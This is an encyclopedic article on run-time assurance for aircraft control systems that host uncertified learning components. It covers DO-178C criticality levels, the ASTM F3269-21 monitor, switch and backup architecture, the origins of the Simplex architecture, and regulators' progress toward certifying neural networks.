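# Untrusted Learning Components in Run-Time Assured Control Systems

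## Certification levels and the parts of a run-time assured system

A run-time assured control system lets a component not certified for the job steer an aircraft, vehicle or spacecraft, while certified parts monitor it and take over when safety is at stake. Engineers use this arrangement when a component is valuable but they cannot produce the evidence regulators normally require. Most of the rules come from aviation.

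A light aeroplane's autopilot could be a neural network that moves the control surfaces and keeps learning as it flies. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a very similar design, a machine-learning autopilot that Mike Vukas of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked out as an example. Its flying improves with experience. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, certified parts cut it off and a backup takes the controls. The pilot is a further backup, and can disengage the autopilot or grab the yoke. The paper also describes an experimental aircraft that has flown with a multi-layer neural network in its flight controller. The network learned the difference between the designers' model of the aircraft and its actual behaviour, and a human safety pilot was the catch-all backup.

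How much proof the builder of such an autopilot owes the regulator depends on what could happen if it went wrong.

### From severity to criticality level

The builder starts with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the system's functions and what happens when each one fails, either by stopping or by doing the wrong thing. An autopilot that quits in cruise with a clear warning gives the pilot some extra work, but one that pushes the nose down just before landing may leave nobody time to react. The worse outcome determines how carefully the builder has to work.

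*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for large transport aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets a permitted probability for each. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has one criticality level for each class, lettered A to E.

| Level | Failure condition | Worst effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
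|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less (for reference only) | 26 |
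| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | 0 |

A probability of one in a billion per flight hour amounts to one event, on average, in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aeroplane. The FAA describes such an event as one that is not expected to occur in the whole service life of all aeroplanes of the type. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from a goal of fewer than one accident in ten million hours from all systems together. That rate is divided by the number of potentially fatal failure conditions on a large aircraft, which is roughly guessed to be a hundred.

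For the catastrophic failures at the top of the table, a low probability isn't enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and tells designers to assume that any one element will fail on any given flight, however unlikely the failure seems. A design that relies on a neural-network autopilot alone to prevent a crash therefore breaks the rule, no matter how reliable the network is.

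These figures apply to transport aeroplanes. The FAA's separate guidance for small aeroplanes, *AC 23.1309-1E*, has four certification classes, so the light aeroplane in the example would not automatically have to meet the one-in-a-billion target. In March 2026, the standards organisation ASTM opened a work item because regulators had noticed complex technology appearing in lower-level aircraft that are exempt from development-assurance requirements (ASTM, 2026).

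Level A describes how the developers built and checked the software. It has no measured failure rate attached, because the table's figure of less than once in a billion hours applies to a failure condition as a whole. Engineers can estimate such probabilities for parts that wear out or break, but software doesn't wear out. The FAA classes a mistake in requirements, design or coding as an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. In a simple system, the builder can still find such errors by testing everything. For a system with complex functions, the agency concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. It instead accepts development assurance, meaning planned and systematic work that gives enough confidence that people have found and corrected the errors. The more severe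 the possible outcome, the more rigorous that work must be.

### What the standards ask for

Most of the guidance comes from two documents. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including the step that derives a level from a hazard. DO-178C, from the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, covers software. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognises DO-178C, and the European regulator has a matching text. DO-178C lists objectives, activities that would meet them, and the evidence that would show a developer has met them. It leaves developers fairly free to choose their methods.

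The work starts with written requirements. Suppose one of them limits the autopilot to 30 degrees of bank. Developers break it down into more detailed requirements and then into code, and they keep a record that links each step to the next. With this record, one can trace the bank limit to the lines of code that enforce it and the tests that exercise them, and trace any line back to the requirement behind it. A line without a requirement is a problem because it might do something nobody asked for.

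The tests also come from the requirements, so they might miss part of the code. Structural coverage analysis checks for this. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the analysis either shows that the requirements-based tests are adequate or yields data for improving them. LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, explains the grades of coverage. Statement coverage means that every executable statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means that every branch has gone both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

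For example, suppose the code orders a climb if the aircraft is low and descending. A single test in which the aircraft is both low and descending runs every statement. Adding a test in which it is neither covers both outcomes of the decision, but code with "or" mistakenly written in place of "and" would pass both tests. The level A criterion requires three tests: low and descending, low but not descending, and descending but not low. The last two expose the wrong operator.

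Some objectives also require independence, which means that someone other than the person who wrote an item must verify it. Level A has the most such objectives.

All of this depends on someone having specified the behaviour and then coded it. A trained network learns its behaviour from data, so much of the usual evidence does not apply to it.

### Design-time and run-time assurance

Everything described so far is design-time assurance, which is evidence gathered before use that a part behaves as specified. The traditional approach requires this evidence for every part, in proportion to the harm the part could do. With run-time assurance, the system instead monitors the untrusted component in operation and overrides it when needed, so the safety of the flight no longer depends on the component behaving correctly.

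*A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), written for the US Air Force, argued for run-time assurance on the grounds that existing verification practice cannot work for software that adapts or has a nearly infinite number of states, because it tries to check every possible state before the system is fielded. If a run-time architecture can provably bound the system's behaviour, the burden of analysis and testing shifts from the component that is hard to verify to the bounding mechanism.

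Run-time assurance does not eliminate design-time assurance. The monitor, the switch and the backup must still be certified the ordinary way, at a level set by the hazard they guard against. The approach assumes that these parts are simpler than the component they constrain. If the backup would have to be as sophisticated as the neural network to keep the aircraft safe, the builder gains nothing from the approach.

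The current standard for run-time assurance is ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions* (2021), usually called F3269-21. Learning is only one of the reasons it gives for having an untrusted component. A manufacturer may want to use an automotive part with a long service record but no aviation paperwork, or a purchased product whose source code is unavailable. Manufacturers also have a commercial motive, because if the certified parts bound the component whatever it does, they can upgrade it after certification with little further approval work. This may be the method's most attractive feature for developers who retrain their network often. ASTM warns designers against using run-time assurance as a substitute for good component design.

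F3269-21 is a recommended architecture, and following it does not certify an aircraft. When ASTM wrote the standard, it noted that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such components. A builder turns the architecture into requirements for a particular aircraft, writes them into its specification and verifies them for that aircraft.

### Once round the loop

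ASTM calls the untrusted component the "complex function", the system that hosts it (here the aeroplane) the "larger system", and the backup controller the "recovery function". The assured components around the untrusted one are an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one backup controller.

At the start of each cycle, the input manager receives sensor readings and messages, some from assured sources and some not, and cleans them up for the other assured components. It drops or flags values that make no sense. In ASTM's example, a magnetometer reading is stored as a 32-bit integer, which can hold numbers in the billions, although a compass heading runs only from 0 to 360. The input manager then checks whether independent measurements agree under a known model of how the aircraft behaves. If the airspeed and pitch imply a steady climb while the altimeter shows a descent,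 one of the readings is wrong. The input manager also attaches figures for accuracy and delay to the data it passes on.

Meanwhile, the neural network computes its command. In normal flight, the switch passes this command to the control surfaces, and the network controls the aeroplane nearly all the time.

The safety monitor compares the system's state with two limits. The outer limit is the set of predefined bounds, and the protection has failed if the system crosses it. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor switches control from the network to the backup controller. If the designer sets the bounds at 60 degrees of bank and the threshold at 45, the backup controller has 15 degrees in which to stop the roll. The margin it needs depends on how quickly it can do that.

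ASTM lets the designer choose whether the monitor checks the network's command, the output of the switch, the behaviour of the aircraft, or a mixture. A monitor that checks only the aircraft's behaviour requires no information about the network. One that reads the command directly can react sooner, but it takes in untrusted data. ASTM's working group was still debating how to route the command when Nagarajan and colleagues wrote. In the published edition, the command passes through the input manager before reaching the monitor.

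The switch is deliberately simple. It takes its selection only from the monitor and always connects exactly one source to the aircraft. The backup controller accepts only assured data and must have a usable output ready when it is selected. It is designed to keep the aircraft inside the bounds and, if possible, bring it back under the threshold so that the monitor can return control to the network.

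ASTM distinguishes four possible outcomes of a flight, illustrated here with bank angles. In the ordinary case, the bank never exceeds 45 degrees and the network keeps control throughout. In the second, the bank reaches 46 degrees, the backup controller levels the wings, and the network resumes control. In the third, the backup controller keeps the aircraft safe but never returns control, perhaps because the network keeps commanding too much bank. The mission may then be over, but nobody is in danger. The system has failed only in the fourth case, where the backup controller cannot hold the aircraft and the bank exceeds 60 degrees.

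A backup controller may therefore be much less capable than the component it replaces. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of ALAADy, a low-altitude cargo drone studied at the German Aerospace Center. Its monitor enforces a geofence, and if the drone crosses it, the backup terminates the flight before the drone reaches a populated area, which no passenger aircraft could do.

The roles don't have to be filled by software either. ASTM uses the example of the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the pilot is the untrusted component. The pilot flies until impact with the ground is imminent, an autopilot performs the recovery manoeuvre, and the pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of terrain. ASTM remarks that a pilot's licence is a form of evidence, but it does not fully cover the ways a disoriented or unconscious human can fail. In Vukas's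 design, the human is instead the last backup.

The loop protects the aircraft only where its parts work, and F3269-21 has a definition for this region, the coverage. For each backup controller *i* the designer computes the set of operating points *B*ᵢ at which design-time evidence shows that it can keep the host system safe. For each monitor *j* the designer computes the set *M*ⱼ at which design-time evidence shows that it can detect misbehaviour. Then

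coverage = (*B*₁ ∪ *B*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

The system may operate only inside that set, which can consist of separate pieces. If the neural-network autopilot could fly at speeds for which no certified backup exists, the builder must either develop one or forbid those speeds. The formula alone is slightly too permissive, since it includes points where a monitor and a backup controller both work but the monitor cannot trigger that controller. Nagarajan and colleagues state more strictly that each point must have a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* backup. Where several monitors disagree, ASTM requires an arbitrator that turns their recommendations into a single selection for the switch.

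### Where the idea came from

The architecture is older than its use for learned software. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a method for replacing control software while the plant is running, and demonstrates it on a chemical vapour deposition system of the kind semiconductor manufacturers use. The suspect part was the new version of the software. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi) addresses a related concern about off-the-shelf components, whose vendors release buggy upgrades whether or not the customer wants them.

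The idea's motto comes from the title of Lui Sha's 2001 article, "Using simplicity to control complexity". In Sha's design, as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, a high-performance controller runs the system, which can switch to a high-assurance controller, so that it has the features of the first and the safety of the second. Sha also argued against having separate teams build different versions of the same software in the hope that they won't share the same faults. Splitting a fixed development budget this way can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. On Foo's reading of the article, a simple and reliable core that keeps the critical functions going matters more.

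It is a little unclear who first applied this to flight control under the name "run-time assurance". Nagarajan and colleagues credit Clark and colleagues with giving the framework that name in 2013. Clark credits the original concept to Barron Associates, a research firm, and Lockheed Martin, and says it was recognized as a key technology as early as 2002. The Barron and Lockheed version, like Simplex, had to predict a violation early enough to switch safely. The 2013 study found that nobody had yet built a common framework for autonomous vehicles, and listed what one would need: algorithms that guarantee safe bounds, versions of them fast enough to run in flight, control over timing, and better modelling tools. In 2015, another Air Force study, by Schierman and colleagues, extended the scheme from the inner control loop up to guidance, flight management and fleet mission planning, and allowed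 several backup controllers in one system.

ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017, as *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. It approved the second edition in July 2021 and published it that November, dropping "flight" and "unmanned" from the title. ASTM still intended the standard mainly for unmanned aircraft, but noted that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. The second edition also added worked examples, including the machine-learning autopilot, and the treatment of multiple monitors. The GlobalSpec standards catalogue still listed it as active in June 2026.

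## Why an uncertified component is assumed to be non-deterministic and adaptive

The run-time assurance architecture can host a neural network that keeps learning in flight or a purchased autopilot whose code never changes. Designers assume that either component could send any command at any moment and that its behavior might change over time. This assumption is probably false for the purchased autopilot, but they make it because they can't prove a stronger claim about its behavior.

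*Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) defines an untrusted component as software that lacks certification at the criticality level the whole system requires. The definition doesn't mention learning or randomness. ASTM F3269-21 similarly defines a complex function as anything that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance practices, and gives non-deterministic algorithms as only one example. Neither definition contains the worst-case assumption that an uncertified component is non-deterministic and adaptive, but the assumption follows from them. Clark and colleagues come close to stating it when they describe run-time assurance as creating a boundary for "non-deterministic, adaptive systems".

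### From missing evidence to the worst case

If the autopilot's developers had followed DO-178C, they would have a written limit of 30 degrees of bank, code that traces to it, and tests of that code. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a set of slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, summarises the standard as a demonstration that software implements its requirements "and nothing else". Because the software has been shown to do nothing else, a safety engineer can justifiably leave "the autopilot suddenly rolls the aircraft upside down" off the list of events that the rest of the aircraft must survive.

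Without certification evidence, the engineer has to allow for the autopilot commanding full left roll, even if nobody thinks it likely. Nobody can exclude that event or give it a probability that a regulator would accept, because a coding mistake has no wear-out rate to measure. The same is true of every other command at every other time. A safety case with the proviso "unless the autopilot commands full left roll" would depend on the missing evidence, so the case has to hold for every output the component can physically send.

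Physics and wiring limit what an uncertified component can do. If the link from the autopilot to the switch can carry only whole numbers from −100 to 100, the autopilot cannot send 5,000, whatever has gone wrong inside it. It can still send 100 when it should send −100, repeat an old value, or send nothing.

In symbols, let *U* be the command set, with silence as one of its members, and let *y*ₜ be what the component observes in cycle *t*. The component is then an arbitrary function *f* from everything it has observed so far to a command:

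*u*ₜ = *f*(*y*₀, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ), with *u*ₜ ∈ *U*.

The assured components either pass *u*ₜ on or replace it. Call the command that actually reaches the control surfaces *a*ₜ. The state of the aircraft changes according to

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *w*ₜ),

where *w*ₜ stands for wind and other disturbances, which come from a set *W* that the designer has specified. If *S* is the set of safe states, and the flight starts from a permitted state, the requirement is

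*x*ₜ ∈ *S* for every *t*, every sequence of disturbances from *W*, and every function *f*.

Considering "every function" amounts to considering every possible sequence of commands. Any program produces some sequence, and any sequence can be produced by a program that ignores its observations and reads commands from a list. The designer therefore doesn't need to know whether the component chooses commands at random or modifies itself over time, because its output is one of these sequences in either case.

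With 201 possible values and 50 commands a second, one second of flight allows about 10¹¹⁵ command sequences, too many to test. The designer doesn't need to test them all if the assured components can establish in each cycle that even the worst next command would leave the aircraft recoverable. Safety then follows cycle by cycle for every sequence.

This treatment applies only to the untrusted component. The aircraft model *F*, the limits on the wind and the behaviour of the assured components are also assumptions, and each needs evidence. The formula also depends on the component affecting the aircraft only through its commands. It does not cover a program that could overwrite the monitor's memory or monopolize a processor that the two share.

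A monitor that allows for the worst next command must intervene sooner, which for a road vehicle means braking earlier. Clark and colleagues recognised this drawback and asked for a boundary wide enough for an adaptive controller to adapt.

### What "non-deterministic" covers

Engineers use the word for at least three different things, and chance is only one of them.

Some algorithms draw random numbers while they run, so the same input can give different outputs. A trained network usually doesn't do this, and once its weights no longer change, it is normally a long, fixed calculation. Training, however, often involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two training runs on the same data can produce different networks. This is presumably why *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers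 from Airbus, Thales, Renault and others, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European working group on AI in aviation, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems in general, which is too broad if read as a claim about chance.

Hardware is another source of variation. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change a sum. In double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. A processor that splits a long sum among parallel units may combine the pieces in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of the network's output. This is usually harmless unless the output is right at a decision boundary. Timing can matter more than rounding. If the control loop needs a command every 20 milliseconds and the network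 occasionally takes 50, the network misses two deadlines and the aircraft goes without a fresh command. Delseny and colleagues acknowledge both floating-point effects and unpredictable response times as concerns, but do not specifically address them.

Developers can remove much of this variation by fixing the random seed and the order of the sums, and by reserving processor time. The network then returns exactly the same output for the same input. It still counts as non-deterministic in the sense that matters for the safety case, because analysts cannot work out beforehand what it will do with an input they haven't tried. Repeatability helps them reproduce a fault they have already seen, but it doesn't help them predict the output for the next camera image, which will differ from all the earlier ones.

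Cofer's team deliberately caused such a failure in a network that estimated an aircraft's position relative to the centreline of a runway or taxiway from camera images. They trained it only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon, and the run-time monitor had to intervene to keep the aircraft safe. A change in the time of day can therefore be enough to make a network fail, without random numbers or faulty hardware. Because the poor training was deliberate, the demonstration can't show how often a properly trained network would fail.

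In this third sense, the purchased autopilot is also non-deterministic if its buyer can't see the source code. The code might be a few hundred lines of ordinary logic, but the buyer can't tell.

### What "adaptive" covers

A component is clearly adaptive if it changes its own parameters in operation. Hook and colleagues report that the FAA was interested in autopilots that adjust to changes in an aircraft's controls or aerodynamics and could keep it controllable after a control surface fails. Nobody had certified such an autopilot when they wrote, which they thought made these autopilots strong candidates for run-time assurance. Testing before delivery is of limited use because the controller may differ after an hour of flight from the one the developers tested.

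A network that doesn't learn in operation can still change between releases, because its developers retrain it on new data and the manufacturer replaces the old version. Cofer describes the goal of ASTM's standard as persuading the FAA that a good enough monitor lets the manufacturer develop the complex function further without recertifying the vehicle. That works only if the original safety case didn't rely on how the old version behaved. If the case holds for every function *f*, it also holds for the next release.

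Years of good behavior don't guarantee that software will keep behaving well, even if it neither learns nor gets replaced. Suppose a program adds one to a counter a hundred times a second and stores it as a signed 32-bit integer. The counter will overflow after about 248 days of continuous running, even if the program has worked correctly until then.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate from a good record also takes a very long time. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of flying *n* hours without one is e^(−λ*n*). To rule out a rate above one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence, the operator would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand failure-free hours only rule out rates above roughly one failure in 330 hours. Both figures assume that the component and its operating conditions stay the same, so the count would restart from zero with a new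 version of the network.

### Why training leaves so little of the usual evidence

Traceability is the first obstacle to avoiding the worst-case assumption by certifying the network in the ordinary way. Suppose the network must locate the runway centreline to within a metre. In conventional software, a developer could trace that requirement to particular lines of code. The network instead has perhaps a million weights, and nobody chose any particular weight to satisfy a requirement. The training algorithm set them all together to reduce the error on the training examples.

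Cofer concludes that one cannot trace anything in a learned component's source code to design intent. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe learned functions as inferred from data instead of hard-coded from requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly concedes that breaking requirements down step by step may not fully describe what such a system does. Engineers often cannot write the detailed requirement at all. For example, they might need a network to find a centreline because they cannot specify exactly which patterns of pixels make one up.

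Structural coverage is also of little help. The code that runs a network is short and repeats the same few operations for each layer, so a single image can execute nearly all of it. If one developer trains a network on good data and another trains the same design on mislabelled images, the two programs have identical code, and the same few tests can give them identical coverage. The difference between a good network and a dangerous one is in the weights, which coverage analysis treats as data. The analysis cannot expose an unwanted function in a network because that function has no separate lines of code.

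Learning also brings in errors that no amount of careful coding removes. Delseny and colleagues describe three:

- Approximation error arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent the true function exactly.
- Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, so the best fit to the sample isn't the best fit overall.
- Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm fails to find even the best fit to the sample.

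The developer of an ordinary program can aim for code that matches its specification exactly. A trained network normally differs from its specification to some degree, and the developer needs to know how large the difference gets on inputs that nobody has collected. Mathematical proof might eventually establish this for some networks, but Cofer judged in 2020 that developers couldn't rely on it yet.

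### Can the component earn partial credit?

Under the worst-case assumption, designers disregard what they know about a component and treat a network that has made ten thousand good landings in simulation the same as a source of random noise. Hook and colleagues, whose group included staff of the FAA, NASA and the US Air Force, thought designers could improve on this assumption. They wanted cheap autopilots in small aeroplanes. A simple two-axis autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, and an installed autopilot was sometimes worth more than the aircraft.

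Hook and colleagues argue that the controller "need not be a total black box". Some evidence that it is capable in part of the flight envelope, under stated conditions such as reliable inertial and guidance inputs, strengthens the certification case. Its developers should design it with run-time assurance in mind, or instrument its code to give the monitor access to the reasoning behind its calculations. Hook and colleagues also point out that software is certified on the basis of quality steps and checklists that raise confidence in it, not exhaustive testing. If the aim is confidence, then testing a function and proving it safe in a particular context should also count, even if its developers followed no recognised process.

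Credit shrinks the set of functions in the formula. The safety case considers only those that meet a guarantee whenever an assumption holds, for instance "if the position data are valid, never roll faster than 10 degrees per second". Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose a takeover needs half a second to take effect and the aircraft can roll at 20 degrees per second. The monitor must then allow for 10 degrees of roll. With the guarantee, it must allow for only 5, so the designer could raise the trigger threshold from 45 to 50 degrees of bank and leave the network in control more of the time.

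But if the network commands a roll faster than the assumed 10 degrees per second, the monitor reacts too late, and the aircraft may exceed its 60-degree limit. If that could cause a crash, the assumption has become a level A claim, and ten thousand simulated landings are not level A evidence. On this stricter view, any credit that the safety case relies on needs proof at the host system's level. The definitions in F3269-21 support this view because they allow only two categories. An entity is assured if there is sufficient evidence that it has met an acceptable level of rigour. Otherwise it is unassured, and the assured components may not directly use and trust it. A designer can get the same benefit by placing a small certified limiter after the network to cut any faster roll command down to 10 degrees per second, but the credit then belongs to the limiter, not the network.

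EASA reasons similarly about AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs for safety without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

Hook and colleagues' worked example fits the strict view better than their general remarks do. It sketches an assurance case for an uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor and a human pilot as the backup. The case calls for evidence about the pilot's training and reaction time, the region in which the aircraft is controllable, and the monitor's ability to disengage the autopilot in time, but none about the quality of the autopilot.

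Their early tests on a small drone also show the weakness of a conditional guarantee. They deliberately fed the drone's autopilot unreliable position data, which would send the drone out of control when the data failed. The monitor watched for implausible jumps in position and handed control to a human pilot. A guarantee that the autopilot was safe if the position data were valid would not have applied when the data failed, so an assured part had to check the data anyway.

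The strict view therefore seems right about the central claim, that the aircraft stays inside its bounds whatever the component does. Evidence about the component is still useful for predicting how often the monitor will intervene and for deciding where the operator should allow the component. Hook and colleagues use it for the second purpose when they propose letting untrusted code run only in tested conditions and only with a suitable recovery mechanism available. A good component may also reduce the risk that remains if the monitor fails, although this is hard to quantify.

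### Direct certification in late 2026

Designers would need the worst-case assumption less if regulators accepted evidence about learned components directly. Regulators are working towards this, but most of what they have published is guidance or drafts.

EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0, from May 2023, sorts applications by how the system and its human user share the work. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems may take decisions and act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA publishes its technical guidance as a series of concept papers, the second of which, from March 2024, extended the guidance from Level 1 to Level 2. EASA reports that certification projects already apply the first two papers through special conditions, which are project-specific requirements that the general rules don't cover.

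EASA took the first step towards general rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It presents the NPA as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The public had three months to comment, according to a copy of the agency's notice that the trade outlet Avionics and Testing Innovations published as *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. When EASA listed its recent work for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it included only the first proposal.

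In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open to comments until 12 August. The draft would extend the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers in which a system improves by trial and reward.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, which stays fixed once it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. A developer can assess a fixed network version by version, but evidence about a network that is still learning may go out of date during the flight.

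Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried out a possible route for fixed networks at the highest level, level A, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Their FAA-sponsored report considers a hypothetical system in which networks use images from three cameras to work out an aircraft's distance and heading from the runway centreline, so that the autopilot can straighten it after touchdown. They replace the usual checklist of objectives with arguments for three "overarching properties", which are roughly that the developers have defined the right behaviour (intent), that the system carries it out (correctness), and that anything else it contains does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). They had earlier tried the method on a level D example and assumed level A here to make the analysis more demanding. They consider the results promising, but they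 cover only networks trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and call for further work. The report is not FAA policy. Another final report in the same US transport library, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The industry standard meant to fill the gap is late. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, as ARP6983/ED-324. A draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, according to the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE has since listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. In *GURU*, a preprint from an American AI company, Grosvenor,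 Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) also describe the standard as in development, and caution that the aviation, nuclear and space documents don't form a single certification regime.

Most of this work starts with supervised learning, which is the easier case. Delseny and colleagues limited themselves to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, which they considered a reasonable first step towards certification. Paul and colleagues also kept to supervised learning. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is further from certification, and one that keeps learning in flight is further still. EUROCAE plans a separate report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

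## Giving the learning component a lower level than the system around it

Until regulators accept direct evidence about trained networks, a builder who wants one to fly an aeroplane has to make safety depend on other parts. Those parts then carry the criticality level required for the hazard, and the network can have a lower one. How much lower is not fully settled. Car makers can lower the network's level to ordinary commercial quality. For the most dangerous functions, the established aviation process does not allow a level below C, and even that would be hard for a network to meet.

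### The hazard sets the level of the assured parts

Hook and colleagues illustrate the basic rule with a run-time assured subsystem that is level A in civil aviation because it has a life-threatening failure mode. Level A processes, design approaches and verification methods then apply to the monitor, the switch and the recovery system, but not to the autopilot they guard. Nagarajan and colleagues apply the same rule to all the assured components in F3269, including the input manager.

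Under F3269-21, the designer considers what could happen if the complex function, here the network, failed. The severity of that outcome sets the level of the components that guard against the failure, rather than the level of the network. If the autopilot could roll the aeroplane onto its back near the ground, it could cause a crash, so the monitor becomes a level A item.

Every assured part needs the full level because a rescue fails if any of them fails. The monitor might detect the roll, but a faulty switch could leave the network connected, or the backup controller could roll the aircraft the wrong way. A switch built to level C would therefore make the rescue less reliable, however carefully the builder had developed the monitor.

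The network can have a lower level than the system around it because aviation engineers assign levels in two steps. They first assign a level to each function, then to the software and hardware items that carry it out (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*). The function "keep the aeroplane at a safe attitude" stays at level A throughout. The network's level drops only in the second step, when the builder makes other items responsible for keeping the aeroplane safe.

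### The machine-learning autopilot, level by level

In Mike Vukas's example for F3269, the autopilot that learns in flight has two layers of protection. Suppose its worst failure is catastrophic and the regulator asks for level A. The monitors, the switch and the recovery control function form the first layer and must all be level A. They are conventional software, so the builder can certify them with existing practices. Vukas argues that this could let small aircraft carry safety-enhancing equipment that would otherwise be too expensive to certify.

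The pilot is the second layer, and a pilot has no criticality level. In Hook and colleagues' outline of an assurance case, the builder instead has to certify that only the pilot can engage the autopilot, that the pilot can disengage it at any time, and that it cannot be engaged when the aircraft is already in an unsafe state. These guarantees depend on certified equipment. A disconnect button that sent its signal through the network's own computer would not work if that computer had frozen.

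The pilot also needs enough time to recover the aircraft, and where there isn't enough, Hook and colleagues suggest another means of recovery, such as a parachute. The pilot may not know who has control, which makes the pilot a weaker second layer than it appears in a block diagram. In their drone tests, the monitor tripped several times per flight, and the handovers became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. After experimenting with delayed alerts, they concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and aggressive one. They also report that F-16 pilots testing automatic ground collision avoidance thought they had flown the recovery themselves, until analysis after the flight showed that the system had started it slightly before they did.

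The builder must also avoid counting the pilot twice. A functional hazard assessment already considers what the crew could do about a failure. If the builder relied on the pilot to lower a failure's rating from catastrophic to hazardous, the assured parts have already dropped from level A to level B, and the builder can't count the same intervention again as an extra layer. Sometimes the pilot's ability to intervene doesn't lower the rating at all. Paul and colleagues rated the failure of their runway-alignment system catastrophic whether or not a human could override it, presumably because there is so little time to correct a steering error just after touchdown.

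### How low the network can go

Since 1996, the aircraft development standard ARP4754 has allowed a system's architecture to reduce the assurance level a part needs. Fenn and colleagues examined what happens to the standard's architectural patterns when the complex part is a neural network.

| Pattern | Failure it guards against | Possible split for a level A function | Difficulty with a neural network |
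|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | None | The one component carries level A | No accepted way to show that it meets the level |
| Active component with monitor | Wrong output | Monitor A, active component C | Simple range checks may miss unsafe outputs |
| Primary with backup | Lost output | Primary A, backup C; for a network, the reverse | The network has to detect its own failure |
| Monitor and backup together | Wrong or lost output | Monitor and backup A, primary C | The monitor may be hard to specify and costly to build |

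The last pattern is the basis of run-time assurance. Fenn and colleagues identify three conditions that current aviation processes attach to it when the assured parts are at level A:

- The network must itself meet at least level C, and the builder may take this reduction only once. If the builder has already used it at the level of the whole system, it isn't available again lower down.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
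- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They think isolation can achieve the last condition in principle, but consider it unclear whether a neural network can meet the other two.

Even at level C, a trained network cannot get through the ordinary DO-178C process. Dropping from level A to level C removes only nine of the standard's 71 objectives. The work gets easier, since level C requires only statement coverage and far less independent checking. But the developer still has to break requirements down and trace them into the code, which a trained network does not allow.

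F3269, by contrast, allows a complex function that has been through no recognised assurance process. ASTM offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance or in combination with it. A builder who uses it instead of design-time assurance for a level A function needs the regulator to accept a departure from ARP4754. Hook and colleagues acknowledged that their approach in many ways does not align with the existing processes, and wrote that any deviation needs its own explicit and very carefully constructed argument.

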